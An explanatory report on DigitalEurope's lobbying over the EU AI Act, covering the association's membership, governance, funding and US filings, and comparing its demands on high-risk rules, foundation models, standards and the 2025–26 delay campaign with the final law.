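# DigitalEurope's lobbying on the EU AI Act

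## DigitalEurope's members, money and leadership, and the law it lobbies on

DigitalEurope is a trade association in Brussels that lobbies the European Union's institutions on behalf of technology companies and of manufacturers, banks and health firms that depend on digital technology. Its members are companies and national industry associations. Much of its recent work concerns the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in June 2026 through a second law, the AI omnibus.

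### The AI Act in outline

Most of the Act's obligations depend on what an AI system is for, and they grow with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four risk levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The omnibus added the ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which takes effect in December 2026. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly face transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level and faces almost no new duties.

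Industry has fought hardest over the high-risk level, because it accounts for most of the compliance cost. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that needs an outside check under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The AI Act applies directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, but its requirements reach AI in products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only through the product laws themselves.

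The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, has heavier duties than the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells diagnostic software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. In some cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, must do the check.

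The Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft the AI standards, and they gave the job to their joint committee, JTC 21. DigitalEurope's *Member Priorities Survey 2025* (2025) describes the association as a partner organisation of CEN-CENELEC and a member of JTC 21, where it joins plenary sessions and regularly comments on the work.

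The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate risks and report incidents. These duties apply regardless of what the model is later used for.

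An EU law of this kind takes its final shape in a trilogue. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt their own version of the Commission's proposal. Negotiators from both then meet behind closed doors, with the Commission taking part, and agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must still approve. DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023), published during the AI Act negotiations, compared the two versions topic by topic and recommended which wording to keep and where to combine them.

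### Members with different stakes

The association was founded in 1999 as the European Information and Communications Technology Industry Association (EICTA), according to ECOOM's *General data about Digital Europe*, an entry in a Flemish registry of organisations. Its membership has grown substantially, and nearly all the growth has been in companies. An undated profile, Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE*, lists 61 companies and 37 national associations. The figures were 109 and 41 in January 2024 (DigitalEurope, 2024) and 120 and 43 by February 2026. DigitalEurope's home page now lists 137 and 45.

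DigitalEurope's members want different things from an AI law. Wikipedia's *DigitalEurope* names Meta, Microsoft, Siemens, Philips and Roche among the members as of September 2024. Amazon belongs too, and Powerbase's *DigitalEurope*, a wiki entry on lobbying, describes Google as a member in 2015. Companies that develop general-purpose models have an obvious interest in light rules for those models. An industrial group such as Siemens may build its products on another company's model, in which case it needs information from the developer to meet its own obligations. Philips and Roche sell medical products that already go through outside checks under medical device law, so they worry about a second round of checks under the AI Act. All of these companies can readily agree on more time to comply and fewer systems in the high-risk class.

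The membership has recently become more varied. The 14 members that joined in 2025 include the carmaker Renault, the tank manufacturer KNDS, the hearing-aid company Sonova and the bank JPMorgan, according to DigitalEurope's *Memorandum* (2025), a budget paper for members.

### How a position comes about

Position papers come out of policy groups, in which members' staff work with the association's own. AI Act implementation belongs to the group on the data economy. Under DigitalEurope's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023) a group should try for unanimity, but it can manage with a good deal less. Suppose 100 members of a group vote on a paper:

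- If no more than 10 keep up their opposition, the paper counts as consensus. The association may record the objection internally but does not publish it.
- If between 11 and 33 hold out, the paper still goes ahead as the view of a "broad majority", and the objectors can have their reservations printed in it.
- If 34 or more hold out, there is no common position, and staff may instead publish a document that sets out the conflicting views.

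Members also promise to maintain an objection only when they think a "highly important interest" of their own is under threat. According to the by-laws, these rules are meant to avoid lowest-common-denominator positions. They also mean that a reader of a published paper cannot tell whether everyone agreed or a tenth of the voters did not.

An Executive Board and a General Assembly sit above the groups. The board has 12 to 20 people, half from companies and half from national associations, and approves major strategic positions. In the Assembly, which includes all members, companies and national associations vote as separate blocs of equal weight. Each company has one vote, each country has three to divide among its associations, and a decision normally needs two thirds of each bloc.

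Members also decide what the staff work on. Each year they sort policy files into categories, and Category 1 files get most of the advocacy, according to DigitalEurope's *Onboarding Survey* (2026). In the 2026 ranking, 138 members took part. The EU's digital simplification package, which includes the AI omnibus, received 87 top votes and AI Act implementation 66, the two highest scores. DigitalEurope's *Memorandum* (2024), the previous year's budget paper, ties staff bonuses to how members rate the association's policy impact.

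### Money, access and Washington

The budget for 2026 foresees income of €10.1 million, against a forecast of €9.2 million for 2025.

| Source of income, 2026 budget | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | €7.45 million | 74% |
| External projects | €1.48 million | 15% |
| Sponsorship | €0.90 million | 9% |
| Policy-related projects | €0.14 million | 1% |
| Interest and other | €0.11 million | 1% |

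A full membership appears to cost about €55,000 a year. The association's budget does not state the fee, but it sets aside €110,000 in case two full memberships go unpaid. At the slightly lower 2025 rate, 120 companies would have paid about €6.5 million of the €6.8 million in membership income forecast for that year. By this rough estimate, the national associations contribute very little of that income, although they have half the weight in the Assembly.

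DigitalEurope receives public money through EU-funded projects. It told its members that it was taking part in 20 of them, worth €5.6 million in total and mainly under the Digital Europe, Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe programmes, and that about a quarter of members participated. Two thirds of the project income in the 2025 budget came from work on digital skills, so calling these grants EU funding for AI lobbying would be an exaggeration, but they do help to pay for staff. Staff account for €8.5 million of the €10.8 million in planned spending for 2026. The association expected to have more than 50 permanent employees in 2025. It is covering the 2026 deficit from a surplus it built up during the pandemic.

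None of these sums is specifically a lobbying figure. Organisations declare their lobbying spending in the EU Transparency Register, where more than 17,000 of them state whom they represent and what they spend, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026). They supply the numbers themselves, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data". With that caveat, an analysis by two watchdog groups placed DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

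The best figures on DigitalEurope's access are its own. It counted 11 EU Commissioners, 35 ministers and 46 corporate chief executives who engaged directly in its activities in 2025, and it held 12 closed-door roundtables. The figures come from a document meant to persuade members to approve a budget, and "engaged" could cover anything from a speech to a working meeting.

DigitalEurope also lobbies in the United States. The *Lobbying Registration* (2025) of Vivid Strategies, a Maryland consulting firm, shows that it took on DigitalEurope as a client in January 2025, with artificial intelligence among the subjects. The firm's lobbyist, Anjelica Dortch, listed the US government's AI Action Plan in her October *Lobbying Report* (2025) and added the American AI Exports Program in her January *Lobbying Report* (2026). In 2026 DigitalEurope also began filing with its own lobbyists. Its April *Lobbying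 Report* (2026) covers only preparation, but its July *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists contacts on AI with the House of Representatives, the State Department, the Executive Office of the President and several trade and telecoms bodies. The July report names two bills, the READ AI Models Act, on documentation for AI models, and the Expanding AI Voices Act, on skills and access to research. The filings are evidence of a transatlantic agenda on AI, but none mentions the EU's AI Act or shows that DigitalEurope asked the US government to press the EU over it.

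### The Director General

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl runs the association as Director General, according to its governance page, which was still online in November 2026. Under the statutes, the Director General is the main spokesperson, approves the wording of minority views before they appear in a paper, and has the final say when a subset of members wants to publish a position in DigitalEurope's name.

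Bonefeld-Dahl also took part in the process that led to the AI Act. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, and she was a member until the group finished its work in 2020. The group's best-known product, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, set out seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency, and the preamble of the AI Act refers back to them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that same month. He wrote that industry had dominated the group, that only four of the 52 members were ethicists, and that the "red lines" he had wanted for uses that should never be allowed had been watered down. His complaint concerns the group as a whole and is not evidence of what Bonefeld-Dahl argued for, but it explains why critics regard the industry seats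 as an early advantage.

Since then her main public platform has been Masters of Digital, the association's yearly conference, which brings company executives together with politicians and officials. The conference also brings in money from sponsors, which DigitalEurope expected to come to €197,000 after costs in 2024.

### Whom does it speak for?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, treats DigitalEurope as a voice of Big Tech. DigitalEurope (2026) rejected the label in February, in a reply that the Business and Human Rights Centre had invited. It wrote that large technology companies are "a small part of a broad membership base" and that it has "a strict one member, one vote policy". It also said that all its corporate members pay the same fee and that its work on the omnibus mainly serves sectors such as machinery, health technology, energy and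 cybersecurity.

The arithmetic supports the reply. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would together make up about 3 per cent of 120 companies, too few to carry a vote and far short of the third needed to block one. The simplification package received 87 top votes, more than a handful of American firms could have produced, so that priority had wide support.

But a vote comes only at the end, and the people who write a paper have a good deal of influence over it. The by-laws allow a member to send "any reasonable number" of staff to a policy group, and as a guideline a topic can stay on the group's work plan if a tenth of the members are ready to contribute actively. That favours companies that can spare the staff. Amazon declares €9 million a year for lobbying the EU, by LobbyControl's count, which is close to DigitalEurope's whole budget. Other members may have no Brussels office, and the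 onboarding survey includes a question for them about how they manage without one.

The large firms are also represented twice, directly and through national associations. The statutes require every corporate member to belong to, or be in the process of joining, at least one national association in a country where it has major operations. Microsoft therefore has its own vote in one bloc and helps form the view of an association in the other. The same is true of Siemens and Roche, so the rule does not favour Big Tech in particular, but it means that the national associations are not an independent counterweight to the companies. Equal fees do not necessarily mean equal contributions either, because sponsorship comes on top of them and the budget papers do not name the sponsors.

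DigitalEurope also describes itself differently to different audiences. It describes its membership as "from across the European industrial spectrum" in the February reply. It describes its corporate members as "among the world's largest IT, telecoms and consumer electronics companies" on its home page, and the filings Dortch made in Washington describe them as "leading US and EU technology companies".

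The drafting history of the AI papers would be better evidence on this question than any of these descriptions, but the by-laws require members to keep draft position papers confidential, including for two years after they leave.

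## What DigitalEurope asked for while the AI Act was negotiated, 2020 to 2024

DigitalEurope had settled most of its positions before the Commission drafted a law. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document that proposed compulsory checks on high-risk AI before it went on sale. In its response, DigitalEurope (2020) accepted regulation by risk but wanted officials to judge each use separately, since hospitals and factories also use harmless AI. It wanted them to consider the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, along with the system's benefits. It was sceptical of checks before sale. It argued that internal governance, industry standards and existing law would often work better, and that any new check should be a self-assessment for the most dangerous uses only.

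The proposal of April 2021 nevertheless extended the EU's product-safety system to AI, including the CE marking that manufacturers put on toys and kettles. DigitalEurope (2021) welcomed the focus on high-risk uses, and most of its objections were practical. The proposal required providers to train their systems on data that was "free of errors and complete". DigitalEurope considered this almost impossible, and sometimes undesirable, because a system that will process messy data in use may need some in its training data. The negotiators largely accepted this objection, and Article 10 of the final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". DigitalEurope also thought that CE marking made little sense for software, but the Act kept it, with a digital version for digitally supplied systems.

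DigitalEurope's *The AI Act* (2022) is a joint statement with its national associations, timed for the Council's adoption of its own version of the law that December. It cited an estimate that compliance would cost a small firm well over €300,000, and asked governments to commit to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It also asked them to allow duties to be divided by contract, end conflicts with machinery and medical device law, and set up one central contact point in each country.

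DigitalEurope then ran what it called a sandbox of its own, although nobody tested an AI system. For *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), the research firm Savanta interviewed nine start-ups and smaller companies that DigitalEurope had picked from the nominees for its Future Unicorn Award. One of them, the chip company Graphcore, was a DigitalEurope member. About two thirds of the participants had only a basic knowledge of the proposal. Several could not tell which risk class their products belonged to, and none could work out what compliance would cost. Not all of them were hostile, and Aleksander Tsuiman of the identity-verification company Veriff welcomed the prospect of one set of rules in place of 27. The interviews are decent evidence that small firms were confused but weak evidence for anything more precise, and DigitalEurope itself called the figures indicative only.

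### The trilogue demands and the final law

In its trilogue paper of October 2023, DigitalEurope preferred Parliament's approach to high-risk classification and national supervision, and the Council's approach to biometrics. The table compares its main demands, apart from those on foundation models, with the 2024 Act. The entries under "Case against" are reasons for the opposing position, not replies to DigitalEurope.

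| Demand | DigitalEurope's argument | Case against | Did the 2024 Act follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OECD-style definition of AI | A wide definition catches ordinary software, and a shared one helps trade | Simple software can also treat people unfairly | Mostly. The definition turns on a system's ability to infer |
| A narrower ban on biometric identification | Parliament's ban would catch useful tools, such as those that detect child abuse material | Identification in public can deter people from protesting | Mostly. The ban covers real-time police use in public places, with three exceptions |
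| A narrower ban on emotion recognition | It can spot a tired pilot or aggression on a train | Employees and pupils can hardly refuse it | Mostly. The ban covers workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| A two-condition test for high risk | Only systems that are risky and also influence decisions need strict rules | Providers would be judging their own products | Partly. Providers judge, within four set conditions, and must register |
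| No FRIA | It duplicates the provider's work and data protection assessments | The provider does not know whom the system will affect | No, but the duty covers fewer deployers than Parliament wanted |
| Automatic recognition of existing product-safety bodies | A new approval round would worsen the shortage of such bodies | Knowing medical devices is different from knowing AI | Partly. Existing bodies may do the checks if they meet added criteria |
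| Strict limits on common specifications | Rules written by the Commission would be worse and harder to apply | Without a fallback, late standards could stall the law | Mostly. The Commission may write them only if standards fail to appear or fall short |
| Mandatory sandboxes | Companies and regulators learn from them | They take up regulators' scarce time | Mostly. Each country must take part in at least one |
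| One national supervisor per country | Several authorities would apply the law differently | One authority may lack knowledge of each sector | No. Countries may have several, with a single contact point |
| At least 48 months to comply | Standards and authorities will not be ready | People go without protection for longer | No. Most rules had a 24-month deadline, and AI in regulated products 36 |

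DigitalEurope clearly succeeded on the definition of AI, although by its own account both institutions were already moving towards the OECD's wording. The 2021 draft had defined AI by listing techniques, including statistical, search and optimisation methods. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the final definition leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. The law therefore covers a model that has learned from past loans to predict who will default, but not a hand-written formula for loan eligibility.

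The AI Act still regulates biometric uses that it does not ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a police search of recorded footage against a biometric database as high-risk, and justify strict rules on the grounds that errors can lead to discrimination and that a feeling of surveillance can discourage people from assembling. Checking that a traveller matches their passport photo is neither banned nor high-risk, a distinction DigitalEurope had wanted.

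DigitalEurope's case against the fundamental rights impact assessment is hard to reconcile with its earlier papers. In 2021 it had argued that risks to fundamental rights depend on how a system is used, and that the provider will often be in no position to assess them. If so, someone else must assess them, and the deployer is the obvious candidate. Its complaint about duplication was stronger, because many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment. DigitalEurope asked that companies at least be able to combine the two, and Article 27 of the Act allows a deployer to build on the data protection assessment. The article also limits the duty mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so most industrial users, the group DigitalEurope had singled out, are exempt.

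Manufacturers got less of what DigitalEurope asked for. A maker of medical devices can have the AI requirements checked within the procedure it already follows, but its notified body must first meet criteria that include expertise in AI. DigitalEurope had wanted these bodies to be recognised automatically because they were already overloaded. They were so short of capacity that the Commission had proposed delaying the medical device rules by at least three and a half years. But overloaded bodies are poorly placed to take on an unfamiliar task. DigitalEurope had also asked that AI in a product count as high-risk only if its output directly affects safety. The Act does not include this condition for products, and manufacturers raised the subject again in 2025.

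DigitalEurope preferred harmonised standards to common specifications because industry helps to write them. But most of the nine companies it interviewed did not know how the standards system worked, and they had less capacity than large companies to influence it. The companies represented on standards committees tend to be those with staff to send. Smaller firms may care more about getting a usable rule on time than about who writes it.

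The sandbox provisions come close to what DigitalEurope requested. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) points out that the participant remains liable for damage to third parties, which DigitalEurope had accepted. DigitalEurope also wanted systems to be presumed compliant with the law once companies successfully completed a sandbox, but authorities need only take the exit report into account. The outcome on supervision looks closer to DigitalEurope's 2022 statement than to its 2023 paper, because the single contact point was its original request.

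The demand for 48 months rested mainly on the standards. Half of the interviewed companies thought they would need six to twelve months once the rules and standards were final, and others expected to take longer. Their estimates reach four years only if the standards take most of that time. The omnibus later moved the deadlines to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*. Those dates are 40 and 48 months after August 2024.

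### A CV tool under five versions of the rule

An example helps explain the dispute over high-risk classification. Suppose a company sells a tool that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a form. The tool does not rank anyone or recommend anything. A recruiter reads the form and decides whom to invite.

The 2021 proposal listed recruitment in Annex III and treated every system on that list as high-risk. The tool would probably have needed the same documentation, risk management, human oversight and conformity assessment as software that rejects applicants by itself. The Council later proposed to exempt systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, which would have helped this company.

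Under Parliament's version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system harmless had to notify the authorities, who then had three months to object. A cautious company would have waited before selling. DigitalEurope predicted hundreds of notifications a month, and delays of up to a year if authorities objected simply to gain time. The prediction was speculative, but the procedure did have a real weakness, because providers would have had to notify regulators about even the most trivial tools.

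Under DigitalEurope's version, a system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if it either made decisions autonomously or informed them directly enough to influence the result and reduce a person's autonomy in deciding. The CV tool meets neither condition, so the company would record its reasoning on file and start selling. An authority could ask for the file, but it would first have to know that the tool existed.

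Under the final Act, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares an assessment (European Commission, *Article 6*, online edition). The company documents its reasoning before sale, as DigitalEurope wanted, and does not wait for approval. But it must also register the tool in an EU database, so authorities can find companies that have exempted themselves and employers can look the tool up before buying it.

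The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include almost the same case, a system that organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission considers the system exempt, although the draft describes its task as narrow and procedural but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The exemption is less open-ended than DigitalEurope's test would have been, because the Commission reads the four conditions as exhaustive. A provider cannot exempt a system outside them by arguing that it is safe or by having a person make the final decision.

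If the company adds a feature that gives each applicant a suitability score, the tool is then profiling applicants. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The original tool already processed personal data automatically, and the score adds the evaluation. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however carefully the recruiter reads the CVs afterwards. Selling the score as a separate module would not change this if the two work together, because the Commission would assess them as one system.

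### Foundation models

The negotiators also had to decide how to regulate models with no particular use. The Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT was released, and the dispute over foundation models, the usual name in 2023 for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, came late in the negotiations. The Council wanted to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Parliament wanted separate duties for every foundation model, whatever its risk. DigitalEurope found it hard to predict which approach would harm innovation less and asked for a light version of either.

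DigitalEurope mainly argued that risk comes from how a model is used. The same language model can summarise football matches for a newspaper and help a bank decide who gets a loan. The model's developer does not know about the loans or what data the bank will enter, and does not control whether an employee checks the result. The bank knows all of this. DigitalEurope concluded that the requirements should apply to the loan system, and that the developer should mainly provide documentation and information so that others can comply. It added that heavy duties on every model would burden European companies that were still deciding whether to build their own.

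This is a good argument against treating every model as high-risk, but a much weaker one for giving developers only light duties, because some faults arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis argued that security gaps and discriminatory biases in a foundation model can spread into all the applications built on it. Leaving the model unregulated, he wrote, would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

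Those firms are often badly placed to bear them. Suppose the bank's model rates applicants lower when their address suggests an immigrant neighbourhood. If the bank rents access to the model over the internet, it normally can't see the training data or the model's internal values. It can test and filter the outputs, and it may be able to train the model further on its own examples, but it can't find the source of the fault or fix it for other customers. Documentation helps only if the developer has looked for the fault, which a duty to share information does not require.

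DigitalEurope partly conceded this in its October paper. It described some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity as essential, and accepted requirements aimed at risks within the developer's control if they were high-level and practical, but five weeks later it was asking for less regulation.

In between, the negotiations had stalled. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured a tiered system with stricter duties for "high-impact" models, including tests before release and audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy refused. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with sanctions only after systematic breaches and a further analysis of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official called the plan "a declaration of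 war". Bareis attributed the governments' stance to pressure from the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a letter of 23 November, sided with the governments. DigitalEurope and 32 national associations signed it, including several from the three countries. They supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency, and warned against regulating Europe's new developers "out of existence". The letter omitted the October paper's acceptance of risk management. The signatories also argued that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact" and that the concept would soon be out of date. They opposed new copyright duties, saying that EU law already lets rightsholders opt out of having their work mined for data.

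The letter is easy to confuse with BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which six other associations published four days later without DigitalEurope. The signatories include BSA, which represents software companies, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA Europe had also led an earlier statement by 15 associations, which asked for rules on high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology. The six associations were more careful about measurement than DigitalEurope. They asked that any technical yardstick reflect scientific consensus and that the criteria have some relation to risk, but did not call measurement impossible. On copyright, however, their statement repeats a passage of DigitalEurope's October paper almost word for word, including the complaint that such legal complexity is "out of place in the AI Act", so either someone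 shared a draft or both groups copied from the same one.

The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept the tiers. DigitalEurope had wanted one part of it, the documentation and information duties that apply to every provider. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must not only evaluate them and report incidents but also reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft and attack. The deal kept codes of practice from the Franco-German-Italian plan as a way for providers to show compliance, but backed them with legal duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

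The Act solves the measurement problem with a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text):

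training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which makes the model subject to the stricter rules.

DigitalEurope was wrong that the law could not draw a measurable line, since a developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training starts. Its second complaint, that the category would not be future-proof, is stronger, because a developer with better methods may get the same capabilities with less computing. The Act leaves some room for correction. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

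DigitalEurope asked for an exemption for models released under free and open licences, with minimal duties for their developers. The Act exempts these developers from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still follow the copyright rules.

DigitalEurope lost on copyright. The Act requires a copyright policy that covers the opt-out, and the preamble extends this requirement to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. DigitalEurope was right that the opt-out already existed, but a photographer who has opted out can do little with that right if she cannot find out what the model was trained on. The compulsory summary of training material at least gives her a starting point for finding out.

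## The campaign to delay and simplify the AI Act, 2025 and 2026

DigitalEurope asked the EU to reopen the AI Act within a year of its entry into force. In April 2025 the Commission presented an action plan for AI that prioritised simpler rules, which DigitalEurope (2025) called "a welcome shift in the right direction". The Commission was also preparing a package to simplify EU digital law, and on 4 June DigitalEurope published *Digital simplification package* (2025), its proposals for the AI part.

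### The June 2025 proposals

For manufacturers, the most important proposal was to move all products in Annex I to Section B. Makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment would then meet AI requirements only through their own product laws, as makers of cars and aircraft do. DigitalEurope warned that applying both laws in parallel would lead to conflicting standards and a shortage of assessors, since only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to apply for the right to check AI. But each product would go without AI-specific rules until the Commission had rewritten the law for it. DigitalEurope also wanted to stop product laws from going beyond the AI Act, so a regulator who discovered a danger specific to surgical robots could not have added an AI requirement to address it.

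The legacy clause exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. DigitalEurope wanted to extend it to GPAI models and to transparency duties, but not to the copyright rules. The extension would have let a developer keep selling an old model without the documentation required for a competitor's new one. DigitalEurope expected updates to bring most models under the rules soon, and feared that without the extension companies would withdraw older models that customers had built products on.

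Four other proposals would have removed or moved powers of oversight:

- **Registration.** DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the EU database of high-risk systems and the national ones for critical infrastructure, which it considered a target for attackers. That is a reasonable worry about power grids, but a public entry for a CV tool gives an attacker very little.
- **Fundamental rights.** Data protection impact assessments would replace FRIAs. DigitalEurope conceded that the two differ in focus, since a data protection assessment covers the processing of personal data and a FRIA the whole system.
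- **Source code.** Authorities would lose their right to inspect it in certain cases. DigitalEurope cited the risk of leaks and a trade agreement with Japan that prohibits forced disclosure.
- **The AI Office.** This Commission department, which supervises GPAI models, would become an independent body with wider powers across the EU. It would also have to consult a new Industry Advisory Council, so it would be further from politicians and closer to business.

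DigitalEurope also asked that a company adapting someone else's general-purpose AI (GPAI) model count as a provider only if the result is a new general-purpose model. Neither this paper nor DigitalEurope's main 2026 paper takes a position on the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for such models. Neither paper discusses the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI, which the Commission has withdrawn.

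### Late standards and a moving deadline

Most high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, and the official target for the standards supporting them was August 2025. According to DigitalEurope, JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, estimated internally that the first would be ready in mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. The committee could start in earnest only after the Act was adopted in 2024. It also had to write many standards from scratch, because existing international ones did not fit the Act's requirements. A company may comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and how to prove that its system meets it.

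DigitalEurope proposed that each requirement apply 12 months after publication of the relevant standard. In its example, if a standard became available on 2 July 2026, the requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. It pointed out that the EU had already postponed its medical device rules several times and argued that an automatic rule would be better than repeated emergency delays.

DigitalEurope's rule would guarantee companies 12 months to prepare after each standard appears, whereas with a fixed date, everyone, including the people the law protects, would know when the protection begins. If the standard on risk management appeared in July 2026 and the one on data quality in March 2027, the two duties would start in July 2027 and March 2028 under DigitalEurope's rule. With a fixed date of December 2027, both would start together, and companies would have 17 months to prepare for the first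 and nine for the second.

The moving deadline also had no final date, so if a standard never appeared, the duty would never apply. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the Commission's fallback, common specifications, as well. The standards bodies, where company staff do much of the drafting, would in effect have decided when the law started. This would have rewarded delay, though there is no evidence that anyone was stalling, and companies have good reasons to want standards. DigitalEurope argued that the mere possibility of common specifications discourages companies from investing in standards, but it could just as well encourage them to finish the standards.

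### From "no pause" to the deal

Some governments and companies also wanted a delay. On 5 June, the day after DigitalEurope published its paper, Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers, and the Czech Republic called for at least two years, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including DigitalEurope members Siemens and Philips, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover GPAI models. The Commission refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause".

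Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* that more than 50 civil society organisations then wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. The signatories, including Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that a delay would undermine accountability and that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was needed. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

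The case for some delay was nevertheless strong, and smaller companies made it too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only eight member states had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities. Small companies in the other member states had no clearly designated regulator to consult, and they also lacked standards to follow.

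On 19 November the Commission changed course and proposed the AI omnibus in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). High-risk duties would start no later than December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for products, but the Commission could bring them forward if it found that standards and other support were ready. The Commission also proposed ending the requirement to register systems that providers had exempted under the Article 6(3) filter. On 16 December, in a separate health package, it proposed moving medical devices to Section B.

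DigitalEurope thought the Commission's proposal was too modest. Its February paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), asked Parliament and the Council to request a separate law containing only the delay, and to take their time over the rest. DigitalEurope had also changed its position on the deadline and now wanted December 2027 and August 2028 as firm dates, because the Commission's version left companies dependent on an official's judgement and could give them six months' notice when they needed 12. Its new demands included an end to CE marking for high-risk AI and a 12-month grace period for transparency duties.

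The argument for passing the delay separately from the rest of the omnibus was that rushing produces bad legislation. Negotiators had until August to finish the omnibus, whereas EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and the AI Act itself took 39. Parliament had also set a precedent in 2025, when it approved a separate delay to the EU's sustainability rules within weeks. But once companies had their delay, they could have pressed for deeper cuts without a deadline, and defenders of the Act would have had nothing left to offer in return.

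On 12 March DigitalEurope repeated the request in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), with 48 signatories from sectors including cars, railways and pharmaceuticals. A day later its Director General, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), made the case to a wider audience in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. It describes a manufacturer whose machines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to distinguish people from other objects, but gave up after looking at the AI Act's requirements.

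The example is weaker than it first appears. She does not name the company, and a camera that decides whether a machine should stop for a person needs testing, because the machine will keep running if the camera mistakes a crouching worker for a fox. Her second example was a carmaker whose staff create 300 small AI apps a week, each of which, she wrote, could count as a new AI model. An app that only uses an existing model is not a new model, although the distinction is less clear when a company retrains the model.

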